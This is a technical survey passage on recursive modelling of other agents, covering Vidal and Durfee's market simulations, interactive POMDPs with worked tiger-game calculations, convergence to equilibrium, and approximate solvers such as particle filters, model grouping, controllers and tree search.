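Predators cooperate with one another, as do batteries, so better predictions tend to help everyone. Vidal and Durfee also studied agents with opposed interests, in a simplified version of the University of Michigan Digital Library, which built library services out of software agents that traded with one another. *The Impact of Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (Vidal and Durfee, 1996) reported the first results, and their *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* gave a fuller account.

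Vidal and Durfee tested agents in a market where five buyers and eight sellers traded one kind of good. In each auction, a buyer asked for bids, the sellers named their prices, and the buyer paid one of them and then found out the quality. A good of quality q bought at price p was worth 3q − p to a buyer. Each seller's quality was fixed, and a good of quality q cost q to produce. They ran every mix of agents 100 times, for 10,000 auctions each time.

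The agents differed in nesting depth. Depth-0 agents had no models of the others and learned from their own rewards which prices worked best. Depth-1 agents predicted each of the others from its past behaviour, which amounts to a sub-intentional model. Depth-1 buyers remembered the quality each seller had delivered, and depth-1 sellers remembered the prices buyers had accepted and rivals had bid. Depth-2 sellers had intentional models, in which the other agents reasoned at depth 1.

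When all the agents were at depth 0, the price settled if all the sellers offered the same quality, but if qualities differed, it kept moving and sellers of poor goods exploited the buyers. At a price of 9, a seller of quality 8 makes a profit of 1 and gives the buyer a value of 15, while a seller of quality 2 makes a profit of 7 and gives the buyer a value of −3. Buyers at depth 0 learned only the average value they got at each price, so they couldn't avoid the sellers of poor goods. The average price rose at first as more sellers offered poor goods, apparently because buyers took a high price as a sign of quality.

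Against such buyers, a single seller at depth 1 did better than an otherwise identical seller at depth 0, but only if the sellers' qualities differed. Its advantage grew in proportion to the *volatility* of the price, which is the share of auctions in which the price changed from the previous one. Vidal and Durfee attribute this to sellers learning faster by watching others than by trial and error, which matters most when conditions keep changing. A seller could therefore use the volatility to estimate how much a model would be worth. But the estimate holds only if the seller knows that all the other agents are at depth 0, and it varies with the population of agents.

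The advantage also shrank as other sellers adopted the same models. Once more than four sellers were at depth 1, a seller at depth 0 earned more than an otherwise identical seller at depth 1.

Extra depth hurt a seller when the buyers were at depth 1. These buyers knew which sellers delivered good quality and bought from them. A seller at depth 1 assumed its buyers were naive and charged too much, so it earned less than an otherwise identical seller that had no models of others. The RMM battery with a student for a partner also gained little, because its reasoning was sound but assumed the wrong kind of partner.

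A seller at depth 2 with correct models of the buyers won the great majority of auctions. It lost its lead only when a competitor's quality exceeded its own by more than 1. This is the study's strongest result in favour of depth, but Vidal and Durfee assumed that the seller's models were perfect, so the result doesn't account for the difficulty of obtaining them.

Vidal concluded that the library's market would probably settle with some agents modelling others some of the time, because modelling takes computation and its benefit shrinks as more agents do it. The simulations directly support the claim that the benefit shrinks. But agents in them paid to produce goods and not to compute, so we can only guess how many would still find modelling worthwhile if they had to pay for the computation.

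## How does recursive modelling work when agents act repeatedly and learn?

The library's buyers and sellers met thousands of times and learned from it, but treated every auction as a separate decision. RMM also treats each decision separately, so R1 can't use it to work out whether watching R2 for a while is worth the delay.

In the earlier example, if R1 saw R2 turn towards P2, it would raise its probability that R2 can see P2 from 0.1 to 0.31. R1 would see such a turn with probability 0.26, and would then switch to P1, for an expected payoff of 2.23 instead of 2. Looking before setting off therefore adds 0.26 × 0.23 ≈ 0.06 to R1's expected payoff, and R1 should wait if the delay reduces its payoff by less than that. An RMM agent can take this gain into account only if its designer works out the figure beforehand and adds "wait and watch" to the payoff matrix.

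Gmytrasiewicz's 2002 sketch was a step towards making this automatic, and compiling its information into payoff matrices reproduced RMM's structures. The finished version starts from the POMDP, which models how a single agent plans.

### One agent and a tiger

A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the agent's actions
- T, the probability that an action leads from one state to another
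- Ω, the observations the agent can make
- O, the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it leads to
- R, the payoff for each action in each state

The agent's belief b gives each state a probability. After taking action a and observing o, the agent revises it:

b′(s′) = β × O(o, s′, a) × Σ b(s) × T(s, a, s′)

The sum runs over the previous states s, and β scales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule with an extra step to account for how the action changed the state.

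The standard illustration is the tiger game, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra used in 1998. An agent faces two doors, with a prize behind one and a tiger behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can instead listen, for a reward of −1, and hear a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After it opens a door, the tiger's position is random again.

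If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. At p = 0.5 that is −45. One growl from the left raises p to 0.85, but opening the door is still worth −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening. Opening is better only if p is above 0.9. A second growl from the left raises p to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, which makes opening worth about 6.7.

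An agent with only one move left gains nothing by listening, apart from avoiding the doors. With three moves, it should listen twice, open the opposite door if the growls agree, and otherwise listen again. The growls agree with probability 0.745, so the plan is worth −2 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 = 2.72. The general formula for the value of a belief is:

U(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) × R(s, a) + γ × Σ Pr(o | a, b) × U(b after a and o) ]

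The first sum is the immediate payoff. The second is the value of the beliefs the agent may end up with, so it includes the benefit of learning. The discount factor γ makes later payoffs count for less in games with no fixed end, and equals 1 in the three-move game.

Suppose a second agent, j, plays in the same room as the first agent, i, and the tiger also moves at random when j opens a door. A POMDP can represent j only as noise in T, and this noise stays the same however much i learns about j. If i assumes that j opens each door with probability 0.1 in every round, two growls from the left raise p to only 0.95, because the tiger may have moved between them. The three-move plan is then worth 1.03 instead of 2.72.

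### Putting the other agent into the state

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi replaced the states of the POMDP with *interactive states*. Each one combines a physical state with a model of j, or with a model of each other agent if there are several. A single distribution therefore represents agent i's beliefs about the tiger, about j, and about how the two are related. T and O depend on the actions of both agents, and R can too.

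An intentional model of j consists of a belief and a *frame*. The frame contains everything else that bears on j's decision: its actions, possible observations and payoffs, how its world and senses work, and how it values payoffs over time. In the tiger game, j's belief is the probability it gives that the tiger is on the left, and its frame includes the 85% accuracy of its hearing and its number of moves left. Belief and frame together make up j's type, in Harsanyi's sense. An agent i that is unsure of j's payoffs can assign probabilities to several frames.

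The sub-intentional models include the no-information model, *fictitious play* and finite-state controllers. In fictitious play, i assumes that j draws its actions from fixed but unknown probabilities, which i can estimate. A finite-state controller switches between a few internal states according to what it observes.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add two assumptions to preserve the agents' autonomy. Under *model non-manipulability*, no agent's action directly changes another's model, so agent i can change agent j's beliefs only by changing something j can observe. Under *model non-observability*, agents cannot directly observe each other's beliefs, preferences or ways of choosing, and must infer them from their effects. An agent can still block another's view or notice that the other's camera is broken, because facts about sensors can be part of the physical state.

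These assumptions also keep j's frame fixed. Agent i can learn that j probably values the prize more than i had thought, but the model does not allow j's preferences to change during the game. It also does not cover an agent that reprograms a partner or reads its memory.

Other researchers were extending POMDPs to several agents with the *decentralised POMDP*, in which a central planner works out a joint plan for a team of agents with the same payoffs and gives each agent its part. An I-POMDP instead describes the problem from the viewpoint of one agent, which plans for itself and may have opponents.

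### Building the levels

To keep the nesting finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the levels from the bottom:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical state only. It is an ordinary POMDP agent and treats the other agent as noise.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about the other agent, which it models as level 0 or sub-intentional.
- A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on upwards.

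In general, an agent at strategy level l considers models of another agent j at any level up to l − 1, so it needn't assume that j is exactly one level below it. It has no intentional models of j at level l or above.

In these terms, R1 in the robot example is a level-1 agent. In its models of R2, R2 considers all of R1's actions equally likely, which amounts to treating R1 as noise. The order of calculation and the rule for ties are also the same as in RMM, but each level now requires solving a POMDP instead of a payoff matrix.

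### One round of the two-agent tiger game

In the two-agent version, each agent has the same payoffs as in the single-agent version, whatever the other does. The agents affect each other only because the tiger's position becomes random when either of them opens a door. When i listens, it also gets a noisy signal of j's action. If j opens the right door, i hears a creak from the right with probability 0.9, and a creak from the left or silence with probability 0.05 each. If j listens, i hears silence with probability 0.9 and each creak with probability 0.05.

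After acting and observing, i updates its belief about the tiger's position s and j's model m:

b′(s′, m′) = β × Σ b(s, m) × Pr(aⱼ | m) × T(s, a, s′) × Oᵢ(oᵢ, s′, a) × Oⱼ(oⱼ, s′, a) × [m becomes m′]

Here a is the pair of actions, and the sum runs over the previous states and models, j's possible actions aⱼ and j's possible observations oⱼ. The last factor is 1 if an agent with model m that did aⱼ and observed oⱼ would end up with model m′, and 0 otherwise. So i's update contains j's update, which in turn contains an update for i if j models i.

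The calculation can be split into two steps. In the *prediction* step, i works out the probabilities of j's actions, the tiger's possible moves and what j may hear. In the *correction* step, i adjusts these probabilities to account for what i itself has heard.

Suppose that i is at level 1, believes the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and knows that j believes the same. Agent i listens. Solving j's level-0 problem shows that j will certainly listen too, so the tiger stays where it is. A growl from the left would raise j's probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a growl from the right would lower it to 0.15. Agent i doesn't hear what j hears, so it has to track both possibilities. If the tiger is on the left, j hears it there with probability 0.85, so the probability that the tiger is on the left and j's belief is 0.85 is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. The probability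 that the tiger is on the left and j's belief is 0.15 is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The same reasoning applies if the tiger is on the right.

Now i hears a growl from the left and no creak. Since both agents listened, the probability of this is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right:

| Tiger | j's belief in "left" | After prediction | Probability of what i heard | Product | After correction |
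|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.325 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.1275 |

The first two rows add up to 0.85, so i gives the tiger the same probability of being on the left as an agent playing alone would after one growl. Although i has had no contact with j, it has also learned something about j, because both agents were listening to the same tiger. The probability that j leans towards the left is now 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. i learned nothing from the silence, because it was already certain that j would listen.

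Creaks matter when i is less sure what j believes. Suppose i is 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, considers every belief j could hold equally likely, and has three moves left. A level-0 j with three moves left opens a door at once only if it is more than 95.5% sure where the tiger is, so i assigns a probability of 0.045 to j opening each door. Now i listens and hears a growl from the right. If there is no creak, i's probability that the tiger is on the left falls to 0.61. If there is also a creak from the right, i's probability that j has just opened a door rises from 0.09 to 0.68, and its probability that the tiger is on the left falls to 0.30.

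If j has just opened a door, it doesn't know where the tiger is, so it will listen next. If i believes j is listening and hears a second growl from the right, i's probability that the tiger is behind the left door falls to 0.07. Agent i then opens that door, although it was at first almost certain the tiger was there.

### What carries over from POMDPs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that three useful properties of POMDPs also hold for finitely nested I-POMDPs.

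An agent's current belief is a *sufficient statistic* for its history, so the agent doesn't need to remember what it observed or in what order. In the round above, i needs to keep only the four numbers in the last column. They contain everything i has learned about both the tiger and j, so i can use them to forecast j's next move.

The second property is that *value iteration*, which starts with any guess about the value of each belief and applies the formula for U repeatedly, converges to a single answer. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. With a largest payoff or loss of 100 and γ = 0.9, 66 passes are enough to reduce the error to 1, and 22 more reduce it to 0.1. The answer is for one agent's problem, given its models, so two agents who each solve their own I-POMDP need not agree about anything.

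Finally, the value function is *piecewise linear and convex*. In the one-move tiger game, it is the highest of three lines: 110p − 100 for opening the right door, 10 − 110p for opening the left, and −1 for listening. With more moves, each line stands for a complete plan, such as listening and then opening the right door if the growl comes from the left. A program can therefore store a list of plans instead of a separate value for each of the infinitely many beliefs.

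Computation time is more of a problem. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP at level l means solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP with a fixed number of moves is *PSPACE-hard*, which in practice means that no known algorithm is fast on every case. If the horizon is infinite, the problem is undecidable, so no program can find the exact optimum in every case, although value iteration can get as close to it as a designer wants.

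The number of models also tends to grow during play. In the round above, i began with one model of j and ended with two, and each further round of listening splits every model again. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) limits the number by tracking only a random sample of the possibilities.

### What a better forecast of j is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 agent with one that treats j's actions as noise, and derived the noise probabilities from the second agent's ignorance of j's belief. With one move left, j opens the right door if its belief is above 0.9, opens the left door if it is below 0.1, and otherwise listens. An agent that considers all of j's beliefs equally likely expects j to open each door with probability 0.1 and to listen with probability 0.8.

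The noise model uses these figures in every round, but the level-1 agent adjusts its forecast. Suppose it listens in the first of three rounds and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Its forecast for the second round is:

| j's action | Level-1 forecast | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Listen | 0.966 | 0.8 |
| Open the right door | 0.025 | 0.1 |

The level-1 agent expects j to listen because j still has two moves left, so it can use what it hears and needs to be more certain before it opens a door. The silence also makes it unlikely that j has already opened one. If j does open a door, the right door is more likely than the left, because j, like i, probably heard the tiger growl on the left.

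With one move left, the level-1 agent and the POMDP agent expect the same payoff, because nothing j does can affect i any more. With two, the level-1 agent expects more because it knows how many moves j has left. With three, it also gains from tracking j's beliefs. A POMDP with a different amount of noise in each round could get part of this advantage without modelling j's beliefs.

The published curves also make the advantage look larger than it is for some starting beliefs. Each curve shows the value an agent expects under its own forecast, and the noise agent's forecast is too pessimistic. If i's starting belief is 0.5 and we ignore creaks, which only the level-1 agent can use, both agents listen twice and open a door if the growls agree. The noise agent expects 1.03 from this plan and the level-1 agent expects about 2.4, but they would earn the same against the same j. Vidal and Durfee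 had avoided this problem in the pursuit game by using the new forecast to evaluate both the old action and the new one.

The forecast does improve the decision if i starts out 96% sure that the tiger is on the left. The noise agent opens the right door at once because it thinks j might move the tiger. Opening has an expected payoff of 5.6, and two rounds of listening afterwards reduce the total to 3.6. The level-1 agent opens at once only if it is more than 97.1% sure, so it listens first, which gives an expected total of about 4.6, calculated with the same payoffs.

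All these values assume that j is a level-0 agent with the frame i attributes to it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi did not run i against a j that reasoned differently, so the example shows the benefit of a correct model, as the depth-2 sellers with perfect models did in the library market.

### Do such agents settle into equilibrium?

Agents who meet repeatedly can correct their mistakes about each other, so they might reach an equilibrium without looking for one. In 2005, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether I-POMDP agents would do so.

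The main reason to expect learning players to reach equilibrium was a theorem about repeated games. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who know their own payoffs, maximise expected utility and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually used, they eventually predict the play accurately and behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They needn't know one another's payoffs or assume the others are rational.

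Compatibility here means *absolute continuity*, which requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the players' real strategies. Giving some probability to the others' actual strategies, the "grain of truth" mentioned earlier, is enough to ensure this.

Kalai and Lehrer's example, which Wyeth and colleagues retell, is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy on the players' list cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If i is fairly sure that j will first defect in round 10, i's best reply may be to defect in round 9, which is another strategy on the list. Players who give every strategy on the list some probability therefore never rule out what the other will do. But if i had considered only defection from round 5 or round 10, and j defected in round 7, i would have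 given that event zero probability and could not use Bayes's rule to update its beliefs.

Absolute continuity is so demanding that it can fail even when an agent learns well. Suppose R2 goes to P2 on a random 70% of days, and R1 uses fictitious play and starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. R1's forecasts approach 0.7, but the condition fails because the long-run frequency is exactly 0.7, an outcome to which R1 initially gave zero probability. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (1995) replaces absolute continuity with a weaker condition, *almost absolute continuity*, which is necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating to lead to Nash equilibrium.

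I-POMDP agents face a harder problem than Kalai and Lehrer's players because they may see neither the state of the world nor one another's actions. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) extended the theorem to this case in *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*. If the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth in a similar sense, their behaviour comes within any chosen margin of a *subjective equilibrium* in finite time and reaches one in the limit.

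In a subjective equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never arise. Suppose the robots repeat their mission every day, and R1 goes to P2 because it thinks R2 will always stay put. R2 does stay put, but only because R1 is at P2. If R1 went to P1, R2 would go to P2 from the next day on, and R1 would get 5 a day instead of 2. R1 never finds this out, because R2 stays put every day, as R1 expects.

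In the 2006 paper, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also report having trouble demonstrating the convergence on a computer, because they found it hard to come up with natural initial beliefs that met the condition. They concluded that this difficulty counts against using equilibrium as the solution for agents in such settings.

One reason for the difficulty may be that the levels are finite. If i and j are both at level 1, each models the other as level 0 at most, so neither has an intentional model of what the other is doing. Raising i to level 2 lets i model j correctly, but j still has no such model of i. Any agent whose level is no higher than its partner's has the same problem. It can satisfy the condition only if one of its simpler models happens to produce the right behaviour, and a designer would have little reason to include that model without already knowing that behaviour. Adding a no-information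 model doesn't solve this. It gives every finite sequence of actions some probability, but these probabilities shrink so fast that, over an endless game, the model effectively rules out any orderly opponent.

Such beliefs are hard to find, but Wyeth and colleagues' class of strategies supplies some. Their later results extend from the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied to games whose players know neither the others' strategies nor the game itself, and may see only part of what happens. In such a game, an ordinary Bayesian player may wrongly think that exploring is too dangerous and so never discover its mistake. Wyeth and colleagues' players use *Thompson sampling* instead. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player plays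 close to a best response to the others approaches 1. But these strategies are only limit-computable, so the theorem gives no guarantee for agents with a finite strategy level and finite time to think.

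## Can interactive POMDPs be solved for problems of useful size?

An agent with limited time can only approximate the solution to its I-POMDP, and the approximations that keep the nested beliefs work only for small problems. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers reported solving problems with up to about 100 physical states, taking from 20 minutes to a little over two hours. By comparison, two robots on a 20 × 20 grid have 160,000 joint positions. Programs that handle much larger problems leave out part of the nested model.

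### Where the difficulty comes from

Even if agent i knows everything about agent j except its belief, there are infinitely many models of j, because j's belief about the tiger can be any number from 0 to 1. A finite starting list doubles with every round of listening, so 50 models become 25,600 by the tenth move.

Separately, the number of beliefs that i itself could come to hold grows exponentially with the planning horizon. In the two-agent tiger game, i has three actions and six possible observations, so it could reach 18 beliefs after one move, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four. Because each extra move multiplies the number by 18, a computer ten times as fast would not let i plan even one move further ahead.

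Each level of nesting then multiplies the work, and from level 2 the belief itself is hard to write down. A level-1 belief can be drawn as two curves over j's possible beliefs, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief assigns probabilities to such curves, and since a curve can have any shape, no fixed list of numbers can describe them all. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz avoided this problem in their tests by choosing simple cases, such as a level-2 agent that considers two particular level-1 beliefs equally likely.

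### Sampling the nested beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *interactive particle filter*, which they published in part in 2005 and in full in 2009, deals with the infinite space of models by sampling it. A *particle* is one possible state of affairs, here a position of the tiger together with a model of j. After i acts and observes, the filter updates its particles as follows:

1. For each particle, solve j's decision problem and draw j's action from its best ones.
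2. Draw the new position of the tiger, given both agents' actions.
3. Make one copy of the particle for each observation j could make, and update j's belief in each copy accordingly.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of j's observation, multiplied by the probability of what i actually observed.
5. Draw as many particles as there were at the start, in proportion to the weights, and discard the rest.

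If j is at level 1 or above, its belief is also a set of particles, so step 3 runs the whole procedure again one level down.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this with the round of the tiger game worked through earlier. They start with two particles, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right, both with j's belief at 0.5. Each particle splits in two, and after rescaling, the four weights match the four probabilities in the exact calculation. The error comes from the last step. If the filter keeps only two particles, there is a 72% chance that both have the tiger on the left, and i would then be certain that it is there when the correct probability is 0.85. With 1,000 particles, the estimate of 0.85 would typically be off by about 0.01.

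The filter is much faster than a regular grid over the space of beliefs, but its advantage shrinks at level 2. With 1,000 particles, updating a level-1 belief in the tiger game took a third of a second, against 85 seconds for the grid. At level 2, the filter took almost 12 minutes and the grid took 77. If every belief has N particles, a level-2 belief contains N² models of i inside its models of j. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, which probably matter less to the decision. With 100, 50 and 25 particles at successive levels, a level-3 agent would have 125,000 models at the bottom, instead of the million it would have with 100 at every level.

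Accuracy is also harder to guarantee at deeper levels. At level 1, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz proved an upper bound on how much payoff an agent can lose through sampling, but the bound is very loose. For two moves of the tiger game with 1,000 particles, it was 41.5, while the largest loss they observed was zero. They found no useful bound for deeper levels, because a small error in j's belief can change j's action and therefore i's whole forecast.

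The filter doesn't reduce the work of looking ahead. With a level-1 belief, the program could plan four moves of the tiger game but ran out of memory at five. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had it sample i's future observations instead of considering all six, so it usually skipped the unlikely ones. This let it plan seven moves in 12 minutes. The gain was small in a larger problem, in which a drone searches a 3 × 3 grid for a target that may move. The drone has only three possible observations, so most of them end up in the sample anyway. Planning four moves took two hours.

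### Grouping models that predict the same behaviour

Agent i needs its models of j only to predict what j will do. Two models are *behaviourally equivalent* if they predict the same behaviour in every circumstance, and i can then keep one of them and give it their combined probability. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) uses this idea to stop the list of models from growing.

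Suppose j has three moves left and assumes that the tiger stays where it is unless j opens a door. Agent i considers three models of j, which differ in the probability j gives to the tiger being on the left. Their best plans are:

| j's belief in "left" | First move | After a growl from the left | After a growl from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Listen | Listen, then open the left door if the next growl is from the right | Open the left door |
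| 0.05 | Listen | Listen, then open the left door if the next growl is from the right | Open the left door |
| 0.5 | Listen | Listen, then open the right door if the next growl is from the left | Listen, then open the left door if the next growl is from the right |

All three models predict that j will listen first, but only the first two are equivalent. Every belief between about 0.004 and 0.1 leads to the same plan. If i gave the models probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it could drop one of the first two and raise the other to 0.5 without changing its own best decision.

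Grouping saves more as the game goes on. After one growl, the three models would become six. But a j that started at 0.5 and heard the tiger on the right now has the same plan for its last two moves as a j that started at 0.05 and heard it on the left. The six models have only three different plans among them, so i needs to keep only three. Before creating a new model, Zeng and Doshi's program checks whether an existing one has the same plan, and if so adds the probability to that model instead.

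But finding out which models are equivalent requires solving them. Zeng and Doshi therefore solve a random sample of models and assume that any other model has the same plan as a solved one if their beliefs are close enough. This assumption can fail near a boundary between plans. For example, beliefs of 0.09 and 0.11 are close but lead to different plans.

A coarser method groups models that predict the same next action, even if their later predictions differ. It would merge all three models in the table, and it never needs more groups than j has actions. However, i's forecast can then include sequences of actions that none of the original models predicts.

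Zeng and Doshi tested these methods on *interactive dynamic influence diagrams*, which represent the same decisions as I-POMDPs as graphs. Nodes stand for uncertain quantities, actions and payoffs, and arrows show which depends on which, so a program can skip calculations between quantities that don't affect each other. *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, by Doshi, Zeng and Chen, developed these diagrams from an earlier design and added a special node for the other agent's models. It also limited the number of models by clustering those with similar beliefs, but the program had to generate every model before discarding any, so it still ran out of memory.

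For a level-1 agent in the tiger game, the program could plan four moves but not eight without grouping. With exact grouping it planned 14 moves in about two hours, and with either approximate version it took about 15 minutes. At level 2, it planned ten moves in 2 hours 48 minutes with exact grouping and in 17 minutes with grouping by next action.

Grouping helps less when j might do many different things. In a version of the drone problem where a fugitive is trying to reach a safe house, Zeng and Doshi's 30 models of the fugitive fell into 16 groups, so exact grouping only about halved the number of models.

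### Replacing models with a small controller

The list of plans that solves a POMDP can grow very quickly with the horizon. *Point-based value iteration* shortens the calculation by sampling beliefs that the agent could reach and keeping only the plans that are best for those. Prashant Doshi and Dennis Perez extended it to I-POMDPs in 2008. Their version reached longer horizons, but i's states still had to include every model that j could come to have.

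Sonu and Doshi (2012), in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, replaced j's models with a small finite-state controller, in which each node (internal state) has an action attached. A controller for the tiger game might have one node for listening and one for opening each door. For any belief j could have, one of the nodes is the best place to start. Agent i therefore needs to track only the tiger's position and j's current node, which makes 2 × 3 = 6 combinations instead of infinitely many.

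The program improves the controllers from the bottom up:

1. It gives the agent at each level a controller with a single random action, and expands it to at most one node per action.
2. At level 0, it calculates what each node is worth in each state. It then replaces a node if some random mixture of actions and next nodes would be worth more in every state.
3. It does the same at level 1, where the states include the nodes of the level-0 controller, and so on up to the top.
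4. When no replacement helps at any level, it adds a few nodes and starts again.

Because the number of nodes stays fixed during the replacements, the problem doesn't grow with the horizon. The resulting controller is a complete strategy for any starting belief and any game length. But the program can get stuck on a controller that no single replacement improves, even though a better one exists. Adding nodes often helps but doesn't guarantee the best controller, so i may predict that j will play worse than it really would.

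In the tiger game, the level-1 controller earned an average of 11.3 in simulation, compared with 5.3 for point-based value iteration. Each extra level raised the average by less, to 12.5 at level 2, 13.0 at level 3 and 13.2 at level 4, while the computing time rose from about one minute to almost an hour.

Sonu and Doshi also solved a problem based on money laundering. One team moves money from a "dirty" pot to a "clean" one through a series of transactions, while the other places sensors on bank accounts, trusts and property, and decides when to confiscate the money. Brenda Ng and colleagues had already modelled this with a particle filter, but their method took more than ten times as long and gave a solution for only one starting belief. Other researchers have used I-POMDPs in defence simulations and to play a game in which rival lemonade sellers choose where to put their stands.

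These are the largest problems, longest horizons and deepest nesting for which the three studies report times:

| Method | Problem | Physical states | Level | Moves planned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter, all observations | Drone, 3 × 3 grid | 36 | 1 | 3 | 21 min |
| Particle filter, sampled observations | Drone, 3 × 3 grid | 36 | 1 | 4 | 121 min |
| Particle filter, sampled observations | Tiger | 2 | 1 | 7 | 12 min |
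| Exact grouping | Tiger | 2 | 1 | 14 | 124 min |
| Grouping by next action | Tiger | 2 | 2 | 10 | 17 min |
| Controllers | Tiger | 2 | 4 | No limit | 54 min |
| Controllers | Drone, 5 × 5 grid | 81 | 1 | No limit | 133 min |
| Controllers | Money laundering | 99 | 1 | No limit | 23 min |

The times come from different computers, all slow by today's standards, so they are a better guide to the scale of each problem than to the relative speed of the methods. No solver handled both many states and deep nesting. Sonu and Doshi's solver could have reached level 2 on the two largest problems, but not within their two-hour limit.

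All these problems have two agents, and adding more multiplies the combinations of actions. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) reduces this growth for cases where it matters how many agents take each action but not which ones. With ten other agents and three actions each, there are 59,049 combinations of actions but only 66 possible sets of counts.

### Search trees and neural networks

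Later solvers avoid working through every state. *Monte Carlo tree search* starts from the agent's current belief and plays out many simulated games, trying moves more often if they have done well so far. It needs only a program that can simulate the problem. *Online Planning for Interactive-POMDPs using Nested Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Schwartz, Zhou and Kurniawati, 2022) applied this to I-POMDPs. Schwartz calls the method Interactive Nested Tree Monte-Carlo Planning in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*. To simulate j's moves, i must predict them, so the search for i depends on searches from j's side at the level below.

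Another way to save time is to model the other agent only when doing so helps. An agent that can't see the other's actions has to infer them from changes in the world, which is difficult if it doesn't know what state the world is in. In Sonu and Doshi's *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, the agent therefore plans as if it were alone at first, and starts to model the other agent once it is less uncertain about the state of the world.

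With neural networks, much of the calculation happens during training. Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019), in *IPOMDP-Net*, built an I-POMDP and a simple planner into a single network. The network learns a model of the environment from rewards, then plans in new versions of that environment. The planner, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear after the next move, so it never gives up reward to gain information. In a tiger game where the agent could also wait with no penalty, it would never listen, because listening reduces its reward by 1 and the planner assumes the tiger's position will be known after the next move anyway.

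Zhang and Doshi (2022), in *sIPOMDPLite-Net*, simplify the model of the other agent instead. They assume that j can see the true state of the world, so i doesn't need to track j's beliefs. They trained their network on expert demonstrations in small grids with a tiger and then ran it on larger maps. This assumption would rule out the example of the two robots and the trees, which depends on what R2 can't see.

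*NestRL* (2026), a method for teams of people and AI systems, keeps the levels but not the explicit beliefs. It trains a policy for each level against a fixed set of policies from the level below. The network compresses the history of play into a short list of numbers, which stands in for the agent's belief about its partner. The trained agent is fast, but its beliefs are harder to read than the four probabilities in the tiger example. It also has to have trained with partners similar to the ones it meets.

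These methods haven't removed the basic limit on nesting. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) notes that the space of beliefs grows exponentially with each level, and that researchers had tested particle filters and tree search for I-POMDPs only on simple games with discrete states. The paper plans for agents moving through continuous space, using a game-theoretic model instead of an I-POMDP.

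### PsychSim's simpler models of other people

PsychSim, a platform for simulating social behaviour that David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella introduced in 2005, makes a different compromise by typically giving each agent a small set of candidate models of another agent. The agent chooses among them according to how well each explains what the other has done, and the designers can let it add more if none fits. Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, describe PsychSim's agents as POMDP planners that hold models of themselves and of each other, and trace the platform's recursive design to Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's 1995 paper.

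In PsychSim, an agent's models of others are deliberately cruder than its model of itself. They can leave out any variable that makes little difference to the modelling agent's payoff, so they are smaller and faster to solve. To allow for the resulting errors, PsychSim usually replaces the assumption that others always take their best action with a *softmax* rule, which gives better actions higher probabilities but never rules any out.

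The softmax rule, like the graded formula of 1993, avoids the abrupt reversals in RMM's predictions. But the designer has to choose or estimate a number for how strongly people favour better options.

Gurney and colleagues present PsychSim as a way to make psychological theories precise enough to simulate. An agent in a social simulation doesn't need the best possible plan, so leaving out detail does less harm there than it would in a reactor.

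### Are simpler models enough?

Results on much larger problems suggest that an agent can often do without nested beliefs. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) describes a tree search in which the other agents follow policies from a known list. The planner simulates games to estimate how well each policy does against each of the others, and uses these estimates to guide its search. As it plays, it updates the probability that the other agents are following each policy. The planner handled problems of up to 10¹⁴ states, a trillion times as many as in the money-laundering problem.

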